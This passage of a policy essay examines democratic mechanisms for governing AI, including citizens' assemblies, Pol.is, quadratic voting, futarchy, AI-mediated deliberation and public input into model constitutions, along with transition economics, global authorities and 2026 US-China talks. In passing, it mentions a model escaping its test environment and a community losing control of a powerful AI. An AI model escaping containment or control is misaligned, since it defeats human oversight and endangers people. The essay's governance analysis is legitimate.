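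Critics also question how far the proposals came from the citizens. The International Energy Agency, in *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*, notes that members heard from experts who disagreed with one another, and that dozens of experts then helped them draft the proposals. *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), by researchers who watched the debates, reports that a strong push for consensus left dissenters little room. An assembly on AI would be more exposed to influence from experts, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Members could reduce these problems by choosing some witnesses themselves and publishing minority reports.

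### Pol.is and Taiwan's record

Pol.is is a website for finding where a large group agrees. Anyone can post a short statement, and others click agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply, so people can't argue on the site. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that get high agreement in every group.

Suppose 700 participants are taxi drivers and their supporters, and 300 are passengers who like a new ride-hailing app. A proposal to ban the app is supported by 95% of the first group and 10% of the second. A proposal to require every driver to carry insurance is supported by 66% and 68%. The ban has more support overall, with 69.5% against 66.6%. Pol.is instead multiplies the levels of support in the two groups, which ranks the insurance rule higher, with 0.45 against 0.10.

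This is roughly what happened in Taiwan. According to Weyl and colleagues, the tools grew out of the 2014 protests, when students occupied the parliament over a trade deal with China and volunteer programmers helped calm the crisis. In 2015 a public consultation called vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber, and statements about insurance and fair competition won support on both sides. New rules in 2016 let taxis take bookings through apps but required licences and insurance. Uber left for two months in early 2017 after heavy fines, then returned by working with licensed rental-car companies.

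By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and its organisers counted some government action on about 80% of them. That rate is higher than France's, but "some government action" is a looser standard, most of the issues concerned digital business, and officials could ignore the results. Use of vTaiwan later declined. Taiwan has since combined online discussion with random selection. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 phone numbers and picked about 450 people to discuss online fraud, much of which used AI-generated fakes of celebrities. They favoured making platforms verify their advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. Parliament passed a similar law in July. Voters were already angry about scams, so the assembly may have affected the details more than the decision to act.

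Open consultations are vulnerable to organised campaigns. If a company recruited thousands of its users to Pol.is, they couldn't easily manufacture agreement, since statements also need support from other participants, but they could form a group big enough to block any statement the company disliked. Selecting participants at random prevents this, because organisers can't choose who takes part.

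Agreement between opposed groups also tends to be vague. California opened its online programme, Engaged California, to all residents in May 2026 and published the results on AI in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes as holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. Few people would object to any of these themes until a legislator specified which harms count and who pays.

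### Quadratic voting and funding

When a foundation matches donations dollar for dollar, the projects that rich donors like get the most. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, favours projects with many donors instead. If n people give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A hundred gifts of $1 yield 100², or $10,000, of which a central fund pays $9,900. One gift of $100 yields $100, and the fund adds nothing.

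The quadratic funding formula is meant to correct the usual underfunding of public goods. If S is the sum of the square roots of all the donations, the next dollar from donor i, who has given cᵢ, adds S/√cᵢ dollars to the project. She keeps giving until another dollar of project funding is worth only √cᵢ/S dollars to her. These fractions sum to 1 across all donors, so the project grows until one more dollar spent on it is worth one dollar to everybody together, which is the efficient amount. The proof assumes that donors know what the project is worth to them, act alone and ignore the taxes that pay for the matching.

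The second assumption, that donors act alone, can be exploited. One person with $100 can open 100 accounts, give $1 from each to a project she owns, and collect $10,000. A hundred real people can do the same by funding a sham project and dividing the money. Weyl and colleagues suggest digital credentials that prove someone is a unique person without revealing who they are. These would stop the fake accounts but not the hundred people working together, since each of them is a real person.

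The platform Gitcoin has paid out tens of millions of dollars this way, mostly for open-source software. It also pays a smaller match on gifts from donors who keep backing the same projects as each other. It can do this because the match is calculated from pairs of donors, so 100 gifts of $1 make 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2 to the match. Discounting pairs that look coordinated makes collusion less profitable, but it also reduces the match for villagers who all honestly want the same well.

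Quadratic voting applies the idea to ballots. Each voter has, say, 100 credits, and casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits, so she can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 on each of four. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank spending bills that would together have cost about $120 million, when they had about $40 million to spend. The ranking was a non-binding recommendation to their leaders.

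Voters can collude here too. If Ann cares only about AI safety and Bob only about roads, each can spend 100 credits to cast 10 votes for their own cause. If they agree to put 50 credits on each cause instead, each casts about 7 votes for both, and each cause gets about 14. Some of this is ordinary political bargaining, but it favours well-organised groups such as AI companies.

### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson, who also attacked the long reflection, proposed a system in 2000 in which people would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". He called it futarchy. For a licensing rule on very large AI models, it would work like this:

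1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, here from 0 to 100.
2. One market trades an asset that will pay $1 per point of welfare in ten years. If the government rejects the rule, everyone gets their money back.
3. Another market trades the same asset, with refunds if the government adopts the rule.
4. The government adopts the rule if the price is clearly higher in the market that assumes adoption.

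If the prices are $62 with the rule and $58 without it, traders expect welfare to be 4 points higher when the rule is in force, but they don't necessarily expect the rule to cause that difference.

Suppose the rule always adds 5 points to welfare, and advanced AI is equally likely to prove safe or dangerous. Without the rule, welfare would be 80 if AI is safe and 40 if it is dangerous. Officials see warnings that traders can't, so they adopt the rule 90% of the time when AI is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe.

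| Officials' decision | Chance that AI is dangerous | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 90% | 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 85 = 49 |
| Reject | 10% | 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 80 = 76 |

A good rule can look harmful because its adoption is evidence that AI is going badly. Similarly, hospitals can look harmful because people who go to them die more often than people who stay at home, but hospital patients were sicker to begin with.

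Supporters answer that in a true futarchy the prices decide, so the decision doesn't reveal officials' private information. This removes most of the problem, though news can still arrive just before the decision and affect both the prices and the choice. The government could remove the rest by deciding one question in 20, chosen at random, with a coin toss and honouring only the bets on those questions. Adoption would then reveal nothing, so prices would measure the policy's effects. But in one case in 40 the government would do the opposite of what the prices favoured, and it's hard to imagine a parliament accepting that for a law on dangerous AI.

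Manipulation is probably a smaller problem than critics fear. A company could deliberately lose money to push a price in the direction it wants, but other traders could then profit by betting against it. In laboratory markets, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders to distort prices and found that the prices were no less accurate. However, the sums were small compared with what an AI company might spend to avoid a licence.

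Futarchy has a deeper problem with the risks that concern longtermists. No trader can collect on a bet about human extinction, so prices will not reflect that risk. No government has adopted futarchy, but MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, has used conditional markets since 2023 to decide its own spending, measuring success by the price of its token. National welfare would be harder to use as a measure, because it changes more slowly than a token price and people disagree about how to define it.

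### AI-mediated deliberation

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help people with different opinions agree on a statement. In 2024 they published experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The software uses these predictions to run a simulated election. Members then rank the best drafts, criticise the winner, and vote again on a revised version. One question takes about 15 minutes.

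*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. These mediators were people playing the role, so an experienced professional might have done better. Groups also became less divided. The first statements gave majorities and minorities weight in proportion to their size, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more than that.

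Which draft wins can depend on the rule that combines the rankings. Suppose three people would score one draft 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. Adding up the scores favours the first draft, 19 to 17, but a rule that protects the unhappiest person favours the second. The team used rankings partly because people are tempted to exaggerate scores. Whoever sets the rule still has power over the result, but outsiders can check the rule, which they can't do with a human chair's impression of what the group wants.

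The experiments used small groups. For a town of 1,000, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten people. The software would merge the tables' statements ten at a time, then merge the ten results into one. Residents could inspect all 111 statements. But a view held by a tenth of the town could disappear at the first step if one person who held it sat at each table, and survive if those people sat together.

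*Habermolt* (2026) treats the reading and writing that people still have to do as the remaining bottleneck, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but one reason to deliberate is that people change their minds in the process, and someone who sends a representative may learn nothing. Other critics object to consensus as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never wanted discussion designed to end in agreement. Tessler and colleagues partly agree. They say a statement can record where a group differs, and they don't intend the system to make binding policy.

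In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes that AI companies ask their users, more than a billion people, what AI should do and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. Live online discussions would then correct the draft, and local, national and global assemblies could replace it if there is time. Landemore admits that the models are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found that some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth.

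The companies would also ask the questions, run the models and be subject to the result. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. That correction took more than a century in some countries, and the case for hurrying is that decisions about AI may be hard to undo.

### Public input into the rules of AI models

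Some companies have already asked the public how their models should behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. McMullan and Frazier explain in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) that developers use such documents to generate training examples and grade a model's answers, so a change in wording can alter how a model treats everyone who uses it.

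In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on them. Researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. So public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But according to Landemore, a small internal team, advised by some outside experts and the model itself, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

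OpenAI went further and changed its rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, in response to public input. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several difficult prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, and the rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Staff turned the disagreements into proposals, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

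OpenAI acknowledges that it chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and didn't show them the final changes. Participants also judged single answers, without considering what would happen if millions of people got the same one. The 80% figure is therefore some evidence that the Model Spec isn't far from public opinion, but it can't show that people would endorse the document if they read it.

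Other efforts give the public an even smaller role. The Swiss team behind the open model Apertus wrote a charter of 11 articles and then surveyed residents on whether they agreed, though it plans to open the charter to wider revision (*Apertus*, 2025). Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears, and 64% feared job losses from AI. The survey included far more people than any assembly, but it collected their opinions without giving them power over decisions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 review of research, concludes that the leading companies have explored democratic control of alignment but have not meaningfully adopted it.

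Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council with more authority. A representative group of 100 Americans would train for three months, serve for two years, and select three constitutions from a pool of candidates, which takes less expertise than drafting them. But the First Amendment would probably stop the government from imposing the council's choice. McMullan and Frazier argue that the parts of a constitution that express a company's values are protected speech. They think the government could still require companies to publish their constitutions, or refuse to buy models whose constitutions it disliked, so the council might do best as an adviser to government buyers.

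### Binding force and speed

None of these procedures has by itself forced a national government to adopt a policy. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly describes its recommendations as advisory, although the government and parliament promise beforehand to answer them in detail. In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia went further and promised a referendum on whatever voting system its assembly of randomly selected citizens proposed. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote but failed because the government had required 60%. In both places the binding decision belonged to the voters, which answers the complaint that nobody elected the assembly's members.

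No leading AI company appears to have promised to follow a public decision it might dislike. The closest thing may be Community Notes on the social network X, where users write corrections to misleading posts. A note appears automatically if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Weyl and colleagues report that notes roughly halve the resharing of those posts. X's managers don't approve each note, but the company owns the software and can change the rule.

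Speed varies enormously.

| Process | Time taken | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| American consultation on who gets donated kidneys | 20 years | New rules |
| French climate convention, first session to climate law | 22 months | A law with part of the proposals |
| Taiwanese assembly on online fraud, meeting to law | 4 months | A law |
| European Union panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | 3 months | 23 recommendations |
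| Anthropic's AI interviews with nearly 81,000 users | 1 week | Survey data |

The Taiwanese case suggests that an assembly can produce law within months if the government wants it to. That is fast enough for deciding who should be liable for AI's harms, but far too slow for responding to a model that has escaped its test environment.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* proposes that assemblies decide how much risk is acceptable and later judge whether officials stayed within that level. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, which takes expertise and sometimes secrecy. For emergencies, an assembly would set limits in advance. It might let officials shut down a dangerous model for two weeks but require a vote in parliament to extend the shutdown. With such limits in place, the American officials who cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 could have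 acted just as quickly, and the public would have had a standard to judge them by.

This answers most of the objection about expertise, but leaves open who makes officials respect the limits. An assembly disbands when its work is done, while a union or political party is still there at the next election. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for unstated assumptions about how democracy works, and the neglect of such lasting organisations is a fair example. Some members of the French convention formed an association to follow up their proposals, but they had no votes or money to withhold.

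Some advocates of public deliberation consider its slowness an advantage. DemNext's *AI Governance* suggests that deliberation could slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose that a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, help pace the development of frontier AI. However, deliberation slows only those who wait for the result, and a company or country that expects its competitors to continue has little reason to wait.

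## Whether a new system could be reached and survive among rivals

Supporters of a new system would first have to put it in place against the wishes of people who benefit from the old one. If citizens then voted to slow down AI, their country would have to coexist with countries that did not. Wright's tests of achievability and viability cover both problems, but designers of new systems have mostly concentrated on the design. In These Times' *Transitioning Out of Capitalism Towards a Green Future* notes that particularly little has been written about how to begin.

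### Three routes out of capitalism

Wright describes three routes in *Elements of a theory of transformation*, a chapter of his book *Envisioning Real Utopias*. In a rupture, a movement takes over the state and quickly replaces the main institutions. "Interstitial" change means building alternatives in the gaps of the existing economy. "Symbiotic" change works through existing institutions, with reforms that give ordinary people more power but also solve a problem for the elite. The last row of the table, which applies each route to AI, is not Wright's.

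| | Rupture | Building in the gaps | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political tradition | Revolutionary socialism | Anarchism | Social democracy |
| Who leads | Classes organised in parties | Social movements | Coalitions that include unions |
| Approach to the state | Attack it | Work outside it | Use it |
| Approach to business owners | Confront them | Ignore them | Bargain with them |
| Possible use for AI | Nationalise every AI company at once | Train models in a cooperative | License developers, which also protects careful companies from reckless ones |

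Building alternatives in the gaps of the existing system is the easiest route to start on, because nobody has to win an election first. *Interstitial Transformation* (2009) describes the hope that small changes will add up until the whole system works differently. But there are few such gaps in frontier AI, since training a leading model costs far more than a cooperative can raise. *Radical Abundance*, reviewed in *In These Times*, proposes "public-common partnerships", in which a public authority and an association of users own something together. Such a partnership could use public money without leaving all the decisions to officials.

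Reforms last longest when the elite also benefits from them, according to Wright's *Symbiotic Transformation* (2009). Other gains tend to disappear once the movement that won them loses strength. His main example is the vote, which elites feared at first but which made capitalism more stable. The drawback was that socialist parties needed middle-class votes to win elections and business investment to stay in office, so they improved workers' lives in ways that strengthened capitalism. An AI licensing law could similarly make models safer while keeping new companies out of the market.

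In his latest essay on his multidimensional economy, Benanav asks how to get from design to implementation. He observes that the institutions in charge of investment treat aims such as sustainability only as limits on the pursuit of revenue. If he is right, a transition has to change how people make investment decisions, and adding more rules afterwards will not be enough.

A government could begin by letting public boards allocate a small part of new investment. Suppose a tenth of the country's capital wears out and needs replacing each year, and the boards allocate 20% of the replacements. After ten years they would have allocated about 13% of the capital. If they allocated all the replacements, the figure would be about 65%. Starting small gives the boards time to learn from their mistakes, but it gives owners time to organise against the boards, as Swedish businesses did against Meidner's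 funds.

Wright also points out that movements tend to win after unplanned changes have weakened their opponents. In the American South, segregation helped landowners control sharecroppers, who farmed the land in return for part of the crop. Sharecropping collapsed in the 1930s and machines later took over much of the farm work, so by the 1950s landowners had less reason to defend segregation. The civil rights movement still had to fight to win, but it faced weaker resistance than earlier movements had.

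AI could weaken support for capitalism in a similar way. Wright thinks capitalism is stable largely because nearly everyone is better off when companies do well. If companies could prosper without employing many people, more people would have a reason to want a different system, but they would have less power to bring it about. Wetzel (2009), in *Erik Olin Wright on the transition to socialism*, criticises Wright for leaving general strikes and workplace takeovers out of his account of rupture, but strikes do little damage to a company that relies on machines instead of workers.

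### The costs of the passage

In *Ruptural Transformation* (2009), Wright asks whether a majority would keep supporting a rupture even in good conditions. He imagines a socialist party that wins an election by a large margin and meets no violence. He still expects a "transition trough", the political scientist Adam Przeworski's term for a period when most people are worse off than they would have been under the old system. Supply chains, credit and prices would be disrupted for a while, and many owners would move their money out before the change began.

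Suppose incomes would have grown by 1% a year under the old system. The new system cuts them by 20% at once, and then they grow by 4% a year. They overtake the old path in the eighth year, and people need about 15 years to make up the income they lost. At an election after four years, the average voter would be earning 10% less than under the old system. Voters also wouldn't know that a recovery was coming because, as Wright notes, a temporary dip looks just like a permanent decline while incomes are still falling. The middle class would probably leave the coalition first, because an egalitarian government would redistribute some middle-class income to poorer people.

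History gives some idea of how large these costs can be:

- **Capital flight.** François Mitterrand's government came to power in France in 1981 and nationalised major banks and industrial companies. Investors moved money abroad, the government devalued the franc three times in about 18 months, and in 1983 it turned to austerity. The nationalisations were only part of the cause, since France was also increasing public spending while its trading partners were in recession.
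- **Falling output.** Poland's output fell by nearly a fifth in 1990 and 1991, when the country moved from central planning to markets, and took until about 1996 to recover.
- **Backlash.** Polish voters returned the former communists to power in 1993. The new government kept most of the market reforms, so a democracy can get through a deep trough without abandoning the change. But Poland's old system had already failed, and Poles could see markets working in West Germany. Supporters of an untried system would have no such example to point to.
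- **Emergency powers.** The opposition won control of Venezuela's parliament in December 2015. A month later President Nicolás Maduro, a socialist, declared a 60-day economic emergency. Parliament rejected it, the supreme court upheld it anyway, and Maduro kept renewing it for years.

Wright expects a socialist government in a long trough either to lose the next election or to cling to power by undemocratic means. Some revolutionaries have hoped to restore democracy once the hard years were over. Wright thinks this very unlikely, because one-party rule rewards ruthless people and destroys the independent groups that a democracy needs. Other kinds of government also hold on to emergency powers. Egypt's state of emergency began after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 and lasted until 2012.

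A constitution can make emergency powers harder to keep. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the members. Venezuela shows that such rules depend on courts willing to enforce them. A government planning a major economic change would therefore do better to secure the courts' independence before it starts.

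Wright concludes that a system-wide rupture is implausible in today's rich democracies, but he allows that mass unemployment caused by technology could change that. If incomes under the old system fell by 3% a year, the new system in the example would overtake it in the fourth year instead of the eighth. AI could therefore make a sharp break more attractive, but it could also give whoever was in power the surveillance and automated police to make emergency rule permanent.

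### Can goodness compete?

A new system that survived the transition would also have to survive its rivals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a general version of this problem in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He argues that competitions reward power, which is different from goodness (things like joy, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak). Whoever gives up some goodness for more power is therefore more likely to win, and if competition goes on long enough, little goodness may be left. Carlsmith is interested in the very long term, so his argument applies to the next few decades only by analogy.

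He sets aside two related problems. He is confident that people will eventually be unable to compete with AI as workers, but their values could still shape the future if AI worked on their behalf. The second problem is that making AI pursue the right values may be expensive, and he assumes that engineers have solved this. Two kinds of competition would still be dangerous.

In a negative-sum race, everyone ends up worse off than if they had all held back. For example, two countries may be in an arms race even though both would prefer smaller armies. All the participants would like a way out, so they can solve the problem by making an agreement they all trust.

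The problem is harder when good values are themselves a handicap. Carlsmith gives the example of a civilisation of "locusts", who care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to live in the galaxy couldn't copy them without destroying what they came for, and an agreement wouldn't help because the locusts have no wish to stop. Carlsmith uses this as a counterexample to the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, which some people hope is true, good agents can always copy the methods of ruthless ones and differ only in how they use what they gain.

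Unlike locusts, most governments want security and prosperity as well as power, so other countries can bargain with them. But some of Carlsmith's less exotic examples apply to countries too. A government could be at a disadvantage if it refuses to lie or to exploit people, spends money on protecting the vulnerable, or takes time to think before using a new technology. Free societies have competed well over the past century, but Carlsmith warns that a hundred years is a small sample for judging every possible political system.

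One member of his audience objected that competition in markets rewards companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to their money, so they would do little for people who had lost theirs. Another suggested that the disadvantages might fall on bad values as often as on good ones. Carlsmith conceded that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", since he gets to choose the most threatening rival imaginable. Free societies also have advantages, such as attracting foreign scientists and finding allies who trust them.

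Carlsmith proposes preventing the locusts from arising, or at least from growing powerful. This might mean banning certain kinds of AI or limiting military power, growth and space settlement. He finds this frightening, because an authority strong enough to enforce such limits could also become a tyranny or halt progress. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such prevention.

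Researchers disagree about how strongly competition affects the way states treat their own people. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argues that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their citizens badly. Liam Patell replies that if there are only two states, welfare can survive in an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing course alone. This is encouraging because two countries, the United States and China, lead in AI. But there may be other equilibria, so the existence of a good one doesn't show that states will reach it.

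### What slower growth costs in security

Suppose two countries have equally large economies and each spend 3% of output on their armed forces. One prioritizes leisure and the environment and grows by 2% a year, while its rival grows by 5%. After 30 years, the rival's economy is (1.05/1.02)³⁰, or about 2.4 times as large. To match the rival's military budget, the slower-growing country would have to spend 2.4 times 3%, or about 7% of its output.

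This is expensive but possible, though the rival's growth rate matters greatly. The table adds the two fastest rates from the AI scenarios that O'Neill and colleagues collected.

| Rival's growth per year | Share of output needed to match it after 10 years | Years until matching takes the whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 121 |
| 18% | 13% | 24 |
| 30% | 34% | 14 |

The Soviet Union competed militarily with a rival that had a larger economy. By American estimates, the Soviet economy in the 1980s was about half the size of the American one, and the country spent around 15% of its output on its military, compared with 6% in the United States. This spending contributed to its economic troubles, though historians disagree about how much.

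A country doesn't always need to match its rival's budget, for several reasons:

- **Alliances.** If three equal countries that grow by 2% a year defend one another, each would need to spend only about 2.4% of its output after 30 years to match the rival growing by 5%. Small countries can be safe with almost no forces of their own. Iceland has no army but belongs to NATO. An ally has to be willing to fight, though, and may ask for something in return, such as faster AI development.
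- **Nuclear deterrence.** A country needs only enough weapons to do unacceptable damage after being attacked. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.
- **Defensive technology.** Ukraine had almost no navy in 2022, but it used missiles and cheap naval drones to push Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea. Where defence is much cheaper than attack, a smaller economy can hold out against a larger one.

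AI could undermine some of these protections. Better sensors and software might let a country find its enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, which would make nuclear retaliation less certain. If drones and robots replaced soldiers, military strength would depend less on a large population and more on a lead in chips and factories. AI can also find weaknesses in an enemy's software, although defenders can use it to find and repair them first.

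A slower country could also lose its independence without a war. It might come to depend on its rival for the AI that runs its hospitals and banks, and the rival could threaten to cut off access, as the American government did to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. A country that wants to grow slowly would therefore be safer if it kept up in a few essential technologies, which would cost much less than keeping up in all of them. But AI is likely to be one of the essential ones, so the country might have to join the race it most wanted to avoid.

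### Many societies under common rules

If one cautious country can't protect itself, a group of countries might agree on rules that let different systems exist side by side. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argues that people differ too much for any one society to suit them all, so utopia should be a framework in which people can found communities or join those that accept them. A community could be socialist, religious or devoted to making money. The framework would stop communities from attacking one another and protect people's right to leave.

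The right to leave protects people from being exploited, but it makes equality hard to maintain. Suppose a community of ten people shares its income equally. Two earn $110,000 each and eight earn $35,000, so everyone gets $50,000. If the two high earners leave for a community that lets them keep what they earn, everyone else's income drops to $35,000. Something similar happened in Israel's kibbutzim, communities that traditionally shared income equally. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that more skilled members were more likely to leave, and that richer kibbutzim stayed closer to full equality. In an economy run by machines, the main worry would be owners leaving with their capital.

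In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) asks whether Nozick's framework could survive advanced AI. The paper describes four possible futures using two variables: cultural integrity, which is how well a society passes on its way of life, and permeability, which is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures hold together** | Isolated societies that nobody can leave | Varied societies that people can move between |
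| **Cultures fall apart** | Stagnation everywhere | One culture takes over the world |

Ramsahoye favours the future with strong cultures and open borders, as a stage that could follow MacAskill's viatopia. AI could push the world away from that future by helping one culture spread everywhere through propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses. It could also do so if governments responded by using AI to screen every message from abroad, which could trap their citizens. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of the article, calls this the symmetry problem, because the defences against takeover also cause isolation. A selective defence that blocked manipulation but let honest arguments through would solve this problem, but nobody knows whether one is possible.

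A country can restrict the flow of information, capital and people separately, so the problem is less severe than it looks when permeability is treated as a single variable. China filters its citizens' internet but lets most of them travel abroad, and Roemer's coupon economy would restrict the movement of capital but not of people. A country could therefore protect an unusual economic system without stopping people from leaving. Protecting an unusual culture would be harder, since people who travel bring ideas home.

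The framework also has to deal with cultures that want to convert or conquer everyone else. Ramsahoye would have a democratic world federation contain them and, if defences against manipulation failed, exclude or even eliminate them. This power would be dangerous to give anyone, because somebody would have to decide which cultures were too expansionist. Liberal societies might be among them, since they have spread their values through trade, films and sometimes war. Ramsahoye wants the transition to rely on voluntary cooperation but would also allow non-violent intervention against governments that stop their people from leaving. Together, these provisions would give the minimal framework many of the powers of a world government.

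Dangerous technology creates a further difficulty for Nozick's approach. Communities can choose their own taxes or religion, but they share the risk of human extinction. If one of them releases an engineered virus or loses control of a powerful AI, people in the others may die too. The common rules would therefore have to cover such technologies even in communities that didn't want to be bound by them.

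### A stronger world authority

Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for stronger global powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom thinks may be due to luck rather than care. Nuclear weapons, for example, need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made them at home from metal, glass and a battery, cities might not have survived.

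The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, the world can't reliably stop states from doing them, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will probably want to cause destruction. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

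Different black balls need different remedies. If ordinary people could build the weapon, governments would need extremely effective policing. If one person in a million would use it, a world of 8.2 billion people would have 8,200 attackers, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them, though he offers it as an illustration of what might be necessary and recognises how easily governments could abuse it. If the danger came from states, for example because whoever struck first would win a war, the world would need an authority that could make governments keep their agreements.

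A world government could solve both problems, but it might also become a permanent tyranny. In the past, dictatorships have lost wars, fallen behind freer neighbours or broken up when the dictator died. A world dictatorship would have no neighbours, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). With automated police and soldiers, such a government would also need few loyal supporters.

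Whether a world government would be safer than separate states depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction and how likely it would be to become a permanent tyranny. Suppose, for illustration, that separate states face a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, or about 18% over a century. A world government cuts the yearly risk to 0.05% but has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. Its combined risk over a century is about 14%, so it is safer if tyranny and extinction are equally bad. If the yearly chance of tyranny were 0.2% instead, the combined risk would be about 22%, and separate states would be safer. No one can estimate these chances accurately enough to know which is safer.

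An authority narrower than a world government might provide most of the safety at less risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has no army and can't tax anyone. A similar body for AI could monitor large data centres and chip factories, but it would be weaker than a world government in a crisis. The agency couldn't stop North Korea, which withdrew from the main nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. AI inspectors would also struggle to tell from outside what a data centre was training, and they couldn't stop someone misusing a small model on an ordinary computer.

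### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Both kinds of global answer would need the support of the United States and China. Their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, held three summits in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September, advanced chips that the United States had licensed for sale to China still weren't reaching China.

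The second summit, in Washington that month, produced more. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump, however, was rejecting guardrails in public while officials discussed them in private (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

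At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Trump said he and Xi had also discussed superintelligence, without defining the term exactly.

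| | Common rules for many societies | A stronger world authority | US-China talks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared limits on dangerous AI | Yes | Yes | "Minimum guardrails" |
| Outside inspection | Probably | Yes | None announced |
| Power to enforce the limits | Some | Extensive | None announced |
| A way to discuss accidents | Yes | Yes | Agreed in September |

The talks therefore fall far short of both proposals. They make the most progress on the problem that Carlsmith considers easier, since neither country gains from an AI accident that the other mistakes for an attack. The chip restrictions show that the American government also wants to stay ahead, which an incident channel does not address.

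Modest agreements can lead to bigger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. By then, each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. AI may not leave as much time. If two countries started with equal economies, and one grew by 2% a year while the other grew by 30%, the slower one would be about a ninth of the other's size after nine years, and the faster one would have much less reason to sign an agreement.

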